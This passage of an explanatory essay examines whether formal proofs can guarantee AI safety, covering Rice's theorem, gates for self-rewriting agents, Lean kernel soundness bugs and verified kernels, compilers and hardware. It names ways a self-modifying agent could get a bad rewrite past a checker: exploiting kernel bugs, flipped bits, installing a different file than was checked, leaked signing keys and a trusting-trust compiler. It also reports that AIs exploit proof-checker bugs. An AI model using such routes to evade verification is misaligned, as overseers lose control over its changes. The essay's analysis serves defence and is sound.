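Tegmark and Omohundro argue that such evidence is not enough. Gödel's completeness theorem states that any sentence true in every mathematical structure that satisfies a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that because computers have finitely many states, a safety property without a proof must have a violation, which a powerful AI may well find. The conclusion is right for a single machine with a complete description, but for a simpler reason. Someone could in principle list every state the machine can reach, and the list would either contain a violation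 or amount to a proof that there is none. The list may be far too long to write out, since one kilobyte of memory has about 10<sup>2466</sup> possible states. The conclusion is false for programs with unlimited memory, where the lack of a proof implies only that the property fails in some structure satisfying the axioms, and that structure need not correspond to any real run of the program.

### Modelling the physical world

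Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. He thought a proof could at best cover a rough approximation of what an AI does in the physical world over a short period.

Omohundro replied that the fundamental laws are known. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll's argument that the Standard Model and general relativity account for everything in ordinary experience. These theories are accurate at energies up to about 10<sup>11</sup> electronvolts, and a chemical bond involves fewer than ten electronvolts. Each branch of engineering also has formal models, with design rules for safe systems.

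In the discussion that followed, one critic doubted that anyone could predict the details of how water freezes from quantum field theory without having seen it happen. In practice, he said, engineers choose a different approximation for each problem and leave wide margins for whatever it misses. A defender of Omohundro answered that a computer with unlimited power would get the right freezing point from the known laws of physics. Both may be correct, but a proof about a real device cannot use such a computer. It needs an approximation with a proven limit on its error, which even a complete set of fundamental laws does not provide.

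Another participant in the discussion, who favoured proof-carrying code, gave a harder example from software. One can prove that a program has no buffer overflows, or that it never runs two motors in opposite directions. It is harder to prove that the program's harmless-looking requests will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet, because the world model would have to contain that server's code and the code of everything else the program might reach. Proving that a piece of synthetic DNA poses no indirect threat to people would be harder still.

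Omohundro then explained that he was concerned with protecting infrastructure: software without security holes, cryptography without mathematical weaknesses, and hardware that does not leak signals. The proofs would hold against a specified class of adversaries. This aim is much more defensible because the designer chooses what to protect and can keep the world model small. But it also does less, and Omohundro agreed that an AI hiding outside the proved infrastructure could be a huge problem.

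Tegmark and Omohundro's plan for stopping a bioterrorist combines the two aims. Guaranteeing that a DNA synthesiser never runs without an accepted proof requires only a theorem about its code, or about its code and chip. They also want the AI that designs molecules to produce only designs that are provably safe for humans. This requires a theorem about outcomes in human bodies, and Dickson's objection fully applies to it.

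The computer scientist Bill Hibbard made a related point about agents that have to learn how their environment works. A proof that such an agent will do well depends on its prior over possible environments. Suppose the register agent has proved that 2 and 6 is a correct pair, but another program might change the 2 to a 3 and bring on the penalty of 1,000. If the prior gives this a probability of 0.1 per cent, writing the pair has an expected utility of

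$$0.999\times 20-0.001\times 1000=18.98.$$

If its prior probability is 10 per cent, the expected utility is −82, and the agent should leave the registers alone. Both results can be proved. A cautious designer could ask for a guarantee that holds for every prior in some large set, but the choice of set is then an assumption. Experience can correct a bad prior unless the first mistake is irreversible.

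### Why no verifier works for every program

Even with a perfect world model and specification, no single method of verification can handle every program. The basic reason is the halting problem. Suppose a program *H* could take any program and report correctly, in finite time, whether it ever halts. Someone could then write a program *D* that runs *H* on *D*'s own code, loops forever if *H* reports that *D* halts, and halts if *H* reports that *D* never halts. *H* is wrong about *D* either way, so no such *H* exists.

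Henry Rice's theorem of 1953 extends this to every non-trivial property of what a program computes, where "non-trivial" means that some programs have the property and others lack it. The registers show how. Take any program *M* and build a new program $P_M$ that first runs *M* in private, without touching the registers, and then writes 3 and 5. If *M* halts, $P_M$ goes on to do the damage. If *M* never halts, $P_M$ never writes anything. Therefore

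$$P_M \text{ is safe}\iff M\text{ never halts},$$

and a verifier that was right about every program would solve the halting problem. For a different property, replace "writes 3 and 5" with any behaviour that gets the opposite verdict from doing nothing. The property does have to concern behaviour. A verifier can easily decide whether a program has fewer than a hundred lines, or whether it contains a write instruction at all.

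Violations are easier to establish than safety. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that may read a program's code and take as long as it likes, but needs finite, checkable evidence for each verdict. For any program that breaks a prohibition, the number of steps it takes to do the forbidden thing is such evidence. Some safe programs have no such evidence. If they all did, anyone could find out whether *M* halts by running *M* while searching for a certificate that $P_M$ is safe, since either *M* would halt or the search would succeed. If the requirement is instead that a program eventually answers every request, there is in general no conclusive evidence either way, because a program that has answered every request so far may fail to answer a later one, and a program that has not yet answered may only be slow.

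The troublesome programs can look ordinary. One of Pérez-Acle's examples goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and takes the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved when he wrote. The program passed all tests of up to a million steps.

He also shows how to build a safe program that a given set of sound rules cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under those rules, and writes 3 and 5 if it finds one. (By a theorem of Stephen Kleene's, a program in any general-purpose language can obtain its own code.) Sound rules cannot certify this program, because it would then find the certificate and do damage. The search therefore never ends and the program never writes, so it is safe but has no certificate. It is only slightly longer than the checker for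 those rules. In four worked examples, the extra code came to less than 950 characters.

### Stronger claims from 2026

Pérez-Acle's proofs hold, but other papers from 2026 draw conclusions from similar mathematics that their proofs do not support. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, starts from the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, $K(x)$. In the 1970s Gregory Chaitin showed that a sound formal system can prove $K(x)>n$ only for values of *n* up to some limit. Otherwise a short program could search through the system's proofs for a string of very high complexity and print it, which would give that string a short description after all. Hasan applies the argument to the combined statement

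$$x \text{ complies with the policy and } K(x)>n,$$

and correctly concludes that it has no proof once *n* is large enough. Here *x* records one interaction with an AI: its input, its output and the policy.

Hasan infers from this that no formal verifier can certify every compliant case above a certain complexity. That does not follow, because a verifier can certify that a case complies without proving anything about its complexity. Suppose the policy requires the record to end in 0. Half of all strings comply, many of them very complex, and a verifier can certify each one by reading its last digit. The unprovable part of the combined statement is the claim about complexity, which is unrelated to safety. Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each case instead of relying on a universal verifier. But he defines certification as the existence of a proof in the formal system, so if his inference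 were right, the proof to attach would not exist.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) is about agents that rewrite themselves. It fixes a rule that turns each program into its successor. It then proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the rewrite leaves safety unchanged, meaning that the program and its successor are both safe or both unsafe. The main conditions are that the successor's behaviour depends only on the original's behaviour, and that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. The proof is correct, because under the paper's conditions, whether the rewrite leaves safety unchanged is a non-trivial property of the original program's behaviour, so Rice's theorem applies.

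Gumbau Mezquita next claims that no algorithm can take a program already certified as safe and decide whether its successor will be safe, but his own example refutes this. In the example, a program counts as safe if it gives an output for every input, and the rewrite produces a program that gives no output except possibly for the input 0. The successor is therefore never safe, and an algorithm that always answers "no" is always right. The original problem was undecidable because no algorithm can tell, in general, whether the present program is safe.

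He also concludes that lasting certificates are possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. A counterexample is an agent that writes 2 and 6, then rewrites itself to write 6 and 2, and keeps switching between the two forever. Its behaviour changes with every rewrite, yet a two-line induction proves that every version is safe.

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove a more careful result about gates that accept or reject an agent's proposed rewrites. No gate can always reach a decision and accept exactly the improvements. In the register example, suppose the current agent does nothing and its proposed successor runs the gate on its own code. The successor writes 3 and 5 if the gate accepts it, and would write 2 and 6 if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts a disaster or turns down an improvement. Letting the gate toss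 coins does not help. If it were right at least two thirds of the time on every proposal, a program could check every possible sequence of tosses, calculate the probability of acceptance, and always give the correct verdict, which the theorem rules out.

Moser and colleagues say that only the combination is impossible. A gate that rejects everything never lets in a bad rewrite, and a gate that accepts only rewrites with a checked proof is just as safe and far more useful. They calculate that such a gate still misses infinitely many improvements. Their theorem scores a program 1 if it halts with the output 1 and 0 otherwise, so a rewrite is an improvement only if the new program succeeds and the old one never does. Running the new program proves that it succeeds, but there may be no proof that the old program never does. If the old program's failure is already certain, a gate that checks proofs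 can accept every real improvement on it.

Statistical gates face a different limit. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) requires a gate to meet two conditions at once.

A gate that screens an agent's rewrites of itself must keep accepting good ones, while its chances of accepting dangerous ones must add up to a finite total, however many rewrites there are. A classifier cannot meet both conditions if its false acceptance rate falls as a power of the number of rewrites, such as 1/*n*². A gate that verifies proofs can do both, and the number of improvements it accepts can grow in proportion to the number of proposals.

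### Programs built to be checked

Rice's theorem applies to a verifier that has to be right about every program. It does not rule out a proof that one particular program is safe, such as the invariant proof for the register program that waits for a signal. Unlike a universal verifier, a designer can also replace a program that is too hard to verify. For example, if the Goldbach program's search is changed to stop at a million, a checker can verify the program by running it to the end. When people raised the halting problem as an objection, Omohundro answered that he aimed to design systems whose safety could be verified, not to verify arbitrary software.

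Pérez-Acle makes the idea exact. Let *P* be the set of all safe programs and *O* the programs that a gatekeeper is obliged to admit. The gatekeeper needs a set *A* of admitted programs with

$$O\subseteq A\subseteq P.$$

Rice's theorem rules this out if *O* is all of *P*, but the task can be easy if *O* contains only programs of some simple, recognisable form. For example, a gatekeeper can recognise by their text the programs with just two instructions, one that loads a number and one that returns it, and all of these are safe. The Linux kernel uses a more elaborate version of this approach for small extension programs called eBPF programs. Its verifier admits those it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some harmless ones.

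The drawback is that the gatekeeper rejects some safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured this loss in small finite models, using the crude rule that a program may not contain the forbidden operation anywhere. The rule admitted 71.9 per cent of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. Better rules reject fewer safe programs. Among all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language, his sound methods certified 98.2 per cent as safe or unsafe, with no errors. These programs are tiny, and the figures do not measure how much ability a general-purpose AI would lose if its designers had to write it in a checkable form.

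Programs that defeat a test also seem rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 per cent were unsafe. An eight-step test missed 30.2 per cent of the longest unsafe programs, but a 128-step test missed none of any length. This is less reassuring for AI than for ordinary software, because an agent that can predict the test may look for unsafe programs that pass it.

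A time limit removes the undecidability, because running a program for *T* steps in isolation shows whether it does something forbidden within those steps. Pérez-Acle proves that any method much faster than this in the worst case must sometimes make mistakes or decline to answer, because a program can run the method on itself and, if the verdict arrives in time, do the opposite.

The time limit also changes what the guarantee covers. Moser and colleagues describe an agent that solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly for the gate's limit, so it scores 0. Each rewrite makes the agent fast enough on one more task but makes it fail another completely. The gate accepts all five rewrites, correctly by its own measure, as the score rises from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the agent can solve given enough time falls from ten to five. This loss involves no deception and appears only when someone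 tests the agent with a longer limit.

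## The program that checks the proof

A gate that accepts only rewrites with a checked proof is no more reliable than its checker. People can no longer make up for a bad checker by reading the proofs themselves. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 years of human work and runs to 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's AI wrote 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

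### Untrusted search and a small kernel

In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type, called a proof term. People rarely write these terms themselves. To prove that 2 + 6 = 8, they give a command such as "simplify", and a large body of software turns the command into a term. Users can extend this software with their own programs (metaprogramming), and an AI system can supply any commands or terms. The kernel works out the finished term's type by fixed rules and compares it with the statement. If the search software has a bug, or the AI guesses wrong, the worst that should happen is that the kernel rejects the term. In *Lean*, their notes for an MIT course, Freer and Subramanian (2026) call this design a natural fit for mathematics done with AI.

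Some proof assistants keep no proof terms. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, defends a design about fifty years old, in which the programming language protects the kernel. Theorems have their own data type, and any program can create a value of that type, but only by calling the rules of inference, so the system does not need to store the proof. Stored proofs can be very large. The exported Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis takes up about 62 gigabytes.

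Storing the proof term allows a different program to check it. Lean's official kernel is written in C++, and Chris Bailey wrote the main alternative, nanoda, in Rust. If each wrongly accepts one faulty proof in a thousand, and their errors are independent, only one faulty proof in a million gets past both. This calculation suits honest mistakes, but someone trying to get past both checkers needs only one faulty proof that both accept, and may be able to build it by combining a bug in one with an unrelated bug in the other.

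### The bugs of 2026

In July 2026 a false proof did that. The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance, and both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False, a statement that by definition has no proof. Every statement follows from False, so a kernel that accepts a proof of False will accept a proof of any statement. If the register agent had relied on this kernel, it could have obtained a "proof" that 3 and 5 have the sum 8 and the product 12.

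Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explained the cause in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Users define a new type by listing its constructors, which are the ways to build its members. A tree, for example, can be a node with a list of smaller trees. This definition is "nested" because "tree" appears inside another type, "list". To handle it, the kernel generates an auxiliary type, a special kind of list for trees, and checks that. But the outer type may have a parameter that none of its constructors mention. The auxiliary type omitted any such parameter, so the kernel never checked what the user had put there. A user could put in an expression that broke the typing rules and later use it to prove False.

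Lean's ordinary front end does check these parameters, so the false proof used metaprogramming to send its definition straight to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting metaprogramming, but de Moura rejected the idea because an attacker can also write compiled proof files directly or alter the computer's memory. So the kernel has to reject bad definitions without relying on any other component.

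Nanoda did check the parameter, but the older version had a different bug. It did not verify the type name in a projection, an expression that picks out one component of a structure. In the false proof, the position that the official kernel skipped held an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Nanoda's bug had been public and fixed for a week when Gopinathan reported Lean's. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's bug. A third checker, Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its treatment of these types was ported from the kernel, so it gave no independent evidence on this part of the proof.

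Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find other programming mistakes in the kernel, which the developers also fixed. Nanoda caught every one of them. Paulson had complained on 30 July that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that a kernel had missed. Selsam's results are a good reply, although they came from a deliberate search for mistakes and not from a false proof that someone had tried to pass off as real.

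The search for kernel bugs continued, and de Moura published a second postmortem on 24 August. He said that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels" and expected more cases, according to the advisory on the July bug from Openwall (2026), a computer security site. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, recalls a short spike of discoveries in Lean's checkers and in other proof assistants, but says he has yet to see an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious" and recommends the strictest checks for them. That seems the right default when an agent benefits from having its proof accepted, since running another checker is much easier than establishing the agent's motives.

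While testing GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer, the security company Trail of Bits found a bug in Lean that lay outside the kernel. The proof in Ilunga (2026), *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, takes a one-byte slice of a string at an astronomically large position. By Lean's logical definition, the result is the empty string, but the compiled function returned the whole original string. One can therefore use the definition to prove that the slice is empty and run the compiled code to prove that it is not. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from this contradiction in a few lines.

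The kernel made no mistake here. Lean has an optional command that lets a proof rely on the result of compiled code, and each use adds an axiom that the result is correct. Anyone who uses Lean to list the axioms behind this "proof" will see the extra one. The developers merged a fix for the memory error about three hours after the report, and within five days they had also made the compiled code match the definition.

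### Proving that a checker is consistent

More checkers and faster repairs make a false proof harder to construct, but they do not show whether one exists. A proof about the checker itself could settle that. Carneiro had been working on such a proof for lean4lean for years. In August 2026 the proof did not yet cover inductive types, the part with the July bug, and de Moura thought finishing it would have exposed the bug.

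Breitner wanted something sooner, so on 30 July he asked Anthropic's Claude to build a checker that would justify each of its own steps in a simple set theory. To reduce 2 + 6 to 8, for example, it would have to prove that both expressions stand for the same set, and to accept 8 as a natural number, it would have to prove that the set for 8 belongs to the set of natural numbers. This would have guaranteed each accepted proof separately, without any theorem about the checker as a whole. The checker worked on a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use. One part became a separate tool, which builds every kind of inductive type out of a few basic ones and proves that the constructed types obey the right rules. This resembles what Paulson recommends, since he objects to kernels that assume complicated constructions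 they could derive.

Breitner's next checker, con-leche, has a proof that covers every run. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision, and Lean began to ship with con-leche in October. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) uses "consistent" to mean that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. An environment is a collection of definitions and theorems. A model assigns a set to each type, and assigns to each expression a member of its type's set. The set for the type False is empty, and a proof of False would have to be a member of that set, so no accepted environment can contain such a proof.

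The theorem rules out July's bug and every other programming mistake in con-leche that could let a proof of False through. It also answers the worry that Lean's logic itself might be flawed. This guarantee does not slow con-leche down. On Mathlib, the program executes about 31 per cent fewer instructions than the official kernel, and it checks the whole library in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

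The theorem is about con-leche's source code, but a computer runs a compiled version. A bug in Lean's compiler, or in the runtime library that handles large numbers, could still produce a wrong verdict. To address this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows con-leche's checking algorithm. Con-ron has a different compiler and runtime, and de Moura thinks it very unlikely that the same bug exists in both. Because each checker's algorithm has a proof, the July trick, which paired programming mistakes in two checkers, no longer works. An attacker would need compiler or runtime bugs that make both checkers accept the same false proof.

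Lean4lean will still be useful once its verification is complete, because it follows the official C++ kernel closely, so a proof about it would be better evidence about the kernel that most people use. Breitner reported on 3 December that AI was rumoured to have finished the theoretical part of the verification, but that nobody had published it.

### What "checked in Lean" should mean

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 17-million-line Lean library written by AI. Eight days earlier, the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) had set out four questions to ask about any such library, especially one written by AI. Within a day of the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) applied these questions to Alpöge's proof and found satisfactory answers to all four.

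| Question | What it guards against | The Riemann hypothesis proof |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the informal one? | A correct proof of something else | Mathlib already contained the statement, and experts had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | An unfinished or broken proof | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported file |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Gaps, extra axioms and altered definitions | Two independent tools matched the theorem to Mathlib's statement |
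| Does the code exploit a kernel bug? | A false theorem | The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers accepted it |

Only people can answer the first question, and the answer is sometimes no. Of the roughly 290 OpenAI papers that came with Lean code in October, the Xena Project counted about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. Answering the second question can require a powerful computer. The Xena Project's reviewer ran out of memory trying to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and succeeded only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

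Sonny's seven tiny Lean files in *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not* show that the questions catch different faults. All seven build, and five of them appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Three of the misleading files pass every kernel, because the trick is in a definition and the proof is valid. The tricks in two more show up in the list of axioms. The last one makes Lean skip the kernel, so only a separate run of a checker exposes it.

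*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports the first day of checks. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorem depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom result matters because Sutherland compiled the files with Lean 4.33.1, which still had the string bug. A proof that relied on compiled code would have depended on an additional axiom.

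Nanoda took nearly 28 minutes on 80 threads to check the exported proof. A newer version of con-leche than the one shipped with Lean accepted all 1,468,418 declarations in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads. The bundled versions of con-leche and con-ron had both declined to give a verdict because the proof used a kind of inductive type that neither supported. By the next day con-ron had checked the proof too. A checker's guarantee covers only the proofs it accepts, so declining a proof does not weaken the guarantee.

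All of these kernels worked from an exported data file, which is never executed. But compiling Lean source code runs any programs its author included, and a malicious one could interfere with a check on the same machine.

### Where the regress ends

If a checker needs a proof, then something has to check that proof, and so on. Con-leche's case is a good one for seeing where this stops. Write *S* for the set theory in which the models live and Con(*S*) for the claim that *S* is consistent. What Lean proves is a conditional:

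$$\text{Lean}\vdash \mathrm{Con}(S)\rightarrow \text{con-leche never accepts a proof of False}.$$

Even a better proof would need the condition. If Lean proved unconditionally that con-leche never accepts a proof of False, con-leche would presumably accept that proof too, since it accepts nearly everything that the official kernel accepts. The system of theorems that con-leche accepts would then prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem only an inconsistent system can do that. Concluding that con-leche is consistent requires reasoning in Lean together with Con(*S*), which is a stronger theory than Lean alone.

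The stronger theory is at least familiar. Hales cites a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner about type theories like Lean's. Standard set theory translates into type theory, and a version of the type theory translates back into set theory with added axioms for inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sets so large that the standard axioms cannot prove they exist. Set theorists have worked with these added axioms for about a century without finding a contradiction. This is empirical evidence that the axioms are consistent, and trust in a verified checker depends on it as much as trust in an unverified one does.

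Consistency also doesn't guarantee that a system's theorems are true, but it is enough for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Like the claim that a program never does some forbidden thing, the hypothesis is equivalent to a statement that a finite calculation would refute if it were false. Consistency is not enough for a theorem that an agent eventually reaches its goal. If a consistent system *T* includes basic arithmetic, then by Gödel's theorem it stays consistent when we add the axiom "*T* is inconsistent". The enlarged system proves that a program searching for a contradiction in *T* will eventually find one, but the program never will. To trust a proof about what an agent will eventually do, one has to believe that what the set theory proves about whole numbers is true, not only that the theory is consistent.

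The other thing left to trust is the program that checked con-leche's proof, which was the official kernel, the one with the July bugs. This is less circular than it sounds, because con-leche's proof is one fixed file. A bug in the official kernel matters to it only if that file happens to depend on the bug, and anyone who suspects this can run nanoda on the same file. An agent that rewrites itself a million times would give its kernel a million proofs to check, and a single exploitable bug could be enough to let a bad rewrite through. Milawa, an older proof assistant that verifies more powerful replacements for its own checker, also has to start from a first checker that people trust for other reasons.

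Tegmark and Omohundro's plan allowed an AI to write code and proofs but never the checker. Con-leche breaks that rule because Claude wrote it. The rule's purpose is still met as long as a different kernel checks the proof about con-leche and people read the theorem. Those readers have to confirm that the theorem, and the definitions of "accepts" and "model" that it uses, mean what de Moura says they mean, but they don't have to read the proof or con-leche's code.

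## Compilers, operating systems and hardware beneath the proof

Breitner made a second version of his verified checker in Rust because a theorem about source code does not cover the compiler that translates it. To succeed, the register program also needs the operating system to load its instructions and give it memory that other programs cannot access. The processor must carry out each instruction as its manual describes, and the memory must keep what the program wrote. In binary, 6 is 0110 and 4 is 0100, so one flipped bit turns the pair 2 and 6 into 2 and 4. Their sum is then 6 and their product is 8, so the agent loses 1,000 even though every proof about its code is correct.

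A flipped bit can do more damage in a gate that checks an agent's rewrites, because the verdict "accept" or "reject" fits in a single bit and one error at the wrong moment could install a successor with a different goal.

### The seL4 kernel

An operating system's kernel has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault in it can invalidate a guarantee about any program running on it. The best-known kernel with a proof of correctness is seL4. It is a microkernel, meaning it does only a few basic jobs, such as keeping programs' memory separate, and leaves files, networking and device drivers to ordinary programs.

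Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, described the kernel at three levels of detail. An abstract specification states what each request to the kernel does, an executable version adds the data structures, and the C code is what people compile and run. They proved that each level can do only what the level above allows:

$$\text{behaviours of the C code}\subseteq\text{behaviours of the executable version}\subseteq\text{behaviours of the specification}.$$

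This relation is called refinement. If the specification never lets one program overwrite another's memory without permission, then neither does the C code, and nobody has to check the C code separately. About 80 per cent of the properties in the proof concern invariants, like the one for the register program that waits for a signal. Invariants are harder to establish in a kernel than in that program because the kernel's parts depend so much on each other. For example, to prove that the links in a queue always point to the right entries, someone has to show that no operation in the kernel breaks them.

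The first complete proof covered 7,500 lines of C and ran to 200,000 lines, about 27 for each line of code. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, testing and student projects had found 16 bugs before the team began verifying the C code in earnest, and verification found another 144. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) puts the effort for this proof at 11 person-years. He adds that effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so doubling the size roughly quadruples the work.

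The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines and now include theorems that the kernel can stop one program from changing another's data or obtaining its secrets without permission. Proofcraft (2026), a company whose chief scientist is Gerwin Klein, completed the secrecy proof for 64-bit Arm processors in August 2026. In June it had proved the correctness of a version for cars and similar systems, in which safety-critical tasks share a processor with less important ones. Heiser had expected that proof to be finished in 2027. So far it applies only to RISC-V, an open processor design. The seL4 proofs also assume a single processor core, although Proofcraft is working on a design that runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core.

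seL4's developers list the proofs' assumptions in *What the Proofs Assume*. The table gives the main ones, each with a way the register program could go wrong if that assumption fails.

| Assumption | How its failure could spoil the register program |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of Arm assembly code are correct | The kernel restores the wrong value when it hands control back to the program |
| About 1,200 lines of boot code start the kernel in the right state | Another program starts with permission to write to the two registers |
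| The assembly code manages the processor's caches correctly | The program reads an old 0 where it has just written a 6 |
| Devices that can access memory directly do not misuse it | A network card writes over the 6 |
| The hardware matches its formal model and stays within its operating conditions | An overheated chip stores a 4 |
| The model includes every channel that could leak information (secrecy only) | Another program works out the pair from timing |

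Virtual memory, which keeps programs apart, is a special case. The developers proved that the kernel meets a list of conditions for using it safely, but the proof checker cannot verify that the list is complete. They write that people have to trust them on this.

### Compilers

The 2009 proof also assumed a correct C compiler. Heiser's team uses GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines and probably many bugs, and C is ambiguous enough that a compiler may give a program a different meaning from the one the proof assumes. One remedy is to verify the compiler. CompCert, an optimising C compiler, comes with a proof that the compiled program does only what the source code allows, provided C defines the source code's behaviour. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts it among the first major successes of large-scale verification. Verifying it took a lot of work,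 since the proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

The seL4 team instead checks the compiler's output. A separate set of tools proves that the machine code of a particular build does what the correctness proof assumes the C code does. If GCC makes a mistake, this proof should fail, so nobody has to trust GCC. The team has to repeat the check for every build, and two of the tools offer less assurance than the proof assistant that checked the main theorem.

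Either method has to deal with an attack that Ken Thompson described in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. Suppose someone alters a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. This change is visible in the compiler's source code, so the attacker adds a second one that makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles a compiler. The attacker compiles this version once and then restores the original source code. Any compiler built from the restored source with the infected compiler will also be infected. An agent that compiles its own successors could have the same problem, with its compiler inserting a changed goal into every successor even though their source code would pass inspection.

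Proving a theorem about a compiler's source code does not stop this attack, because some other compiler has to translate the source. The team behind CakeML, a verified compiler for a language in the ML family, avoided this problem by running the compiler on its own source code inside a proof assistant, so their theorem covers the compiler's machine code. David Wheeler proposed a test that takes less work. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the final program matches the suspect compiler bit for bit, the suspect is clean unless the unrelated compiler contains the same trick. *Guarantees in Security* (Böhme, 2024) lists this "infinite regress of trust" among nine reasons to assume that any large system has security flaws.

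AI systems have made it practical to prove theorems directly about machine code, leaving out the compiler. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover inputs under 64 megabytes and a model of Linux on RISC-V, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved that the code for the messaging app Signal's encryption protocol keeps several of the protocol's security guarantees. The proofs take up 6.5 million lines, but people have to trust only about 26,000, which state the guarantees and describe what the machine instructions do.

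Most computers use x86 or Arm processors, and x86 is much harder to model than RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete x86 program, from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. On the processor that Leip's team chose, the usual Linux library compares two strings with a routine of 316 instructions, including 45 jumps. A simpler library on RISC-V needs 14 instructions, including 4 jumps. The theorem assumes that exact processor, a kernel that never refuses a request for memory, and no interference from outside the program. A verified kernel could justify the last assumption, but Linux has not been verified.

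### Bugs at the edges of verified code

Tests of verified systems give some idea of how much these assumptions matter. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang and colleagues (2011) wrote Csmith, a program that generates random C programs, compiles them with several compilers and compares the results. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested, including the verified compiler CompCert, produced wrong code at some point. CompCert's wrong-code errors came from its front end, which had no proof at the time. CompCert also produced an instruction with a number too large for the 16 bits available, because its model of the processor left out this limit. After about six years of processor time, they had found no wrong-code errors in the version of CompCert under development in early 2011.

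The developers of seL4 quote this result alongside their own record. In more than 15 years of testing and use since 2009, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code, while the developers have found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. The same people wrote both kinds of code, so the comparison is fairly good evidence that the proof explains the difference. But the unverified code deals directly with the hardware, so it might have had more bugs anyway.

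Fonseca and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in three verified research systems that keep data consistent across several computers. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and other software. Three were in the specifications and two were in the verification tools, one of which reported success after the prover it relied on had crashed. They found no bugs in the verified protocols.

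An agent's gate would also have a layer like this, which has to read a proposed rewrite from disk, pass it to the checker, and install it if the checker accepts it. If this code passes one file to the checker and installs another, the agent will have a valid proof, but not about the program it installed.

### Leaks and flipped bits

The hardware below this code can fail in ways that its formal model leaves out. One example is the Spectre attack, which became public in January 2018. A processor often reaches a branch in a program before it knows which way the program will go. To save time, it guesses and runs ahead, then discards the results if the guess was wrong. But the discarded work may have loaded data into the cache, a small, fast memory, which makes later reads of that data quicker. By measuring the difference, an attacker can work out secrets that the program never revealed. Meltdown,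 a related attack made public at the same time, reads the kernel's memory.

Böhme counts Spectre as a violation of seL4's secrecy guarantee. The theorem is still correct because its model doesn't include timing, and the developers acknowledge that real hardware has channels the model omits. Such a leak could affect an agent's goal indirectly, by revealing the key that a gate uses to sign approved rewrites. Anyone with the key could sign a rewrite that no checker had seen.

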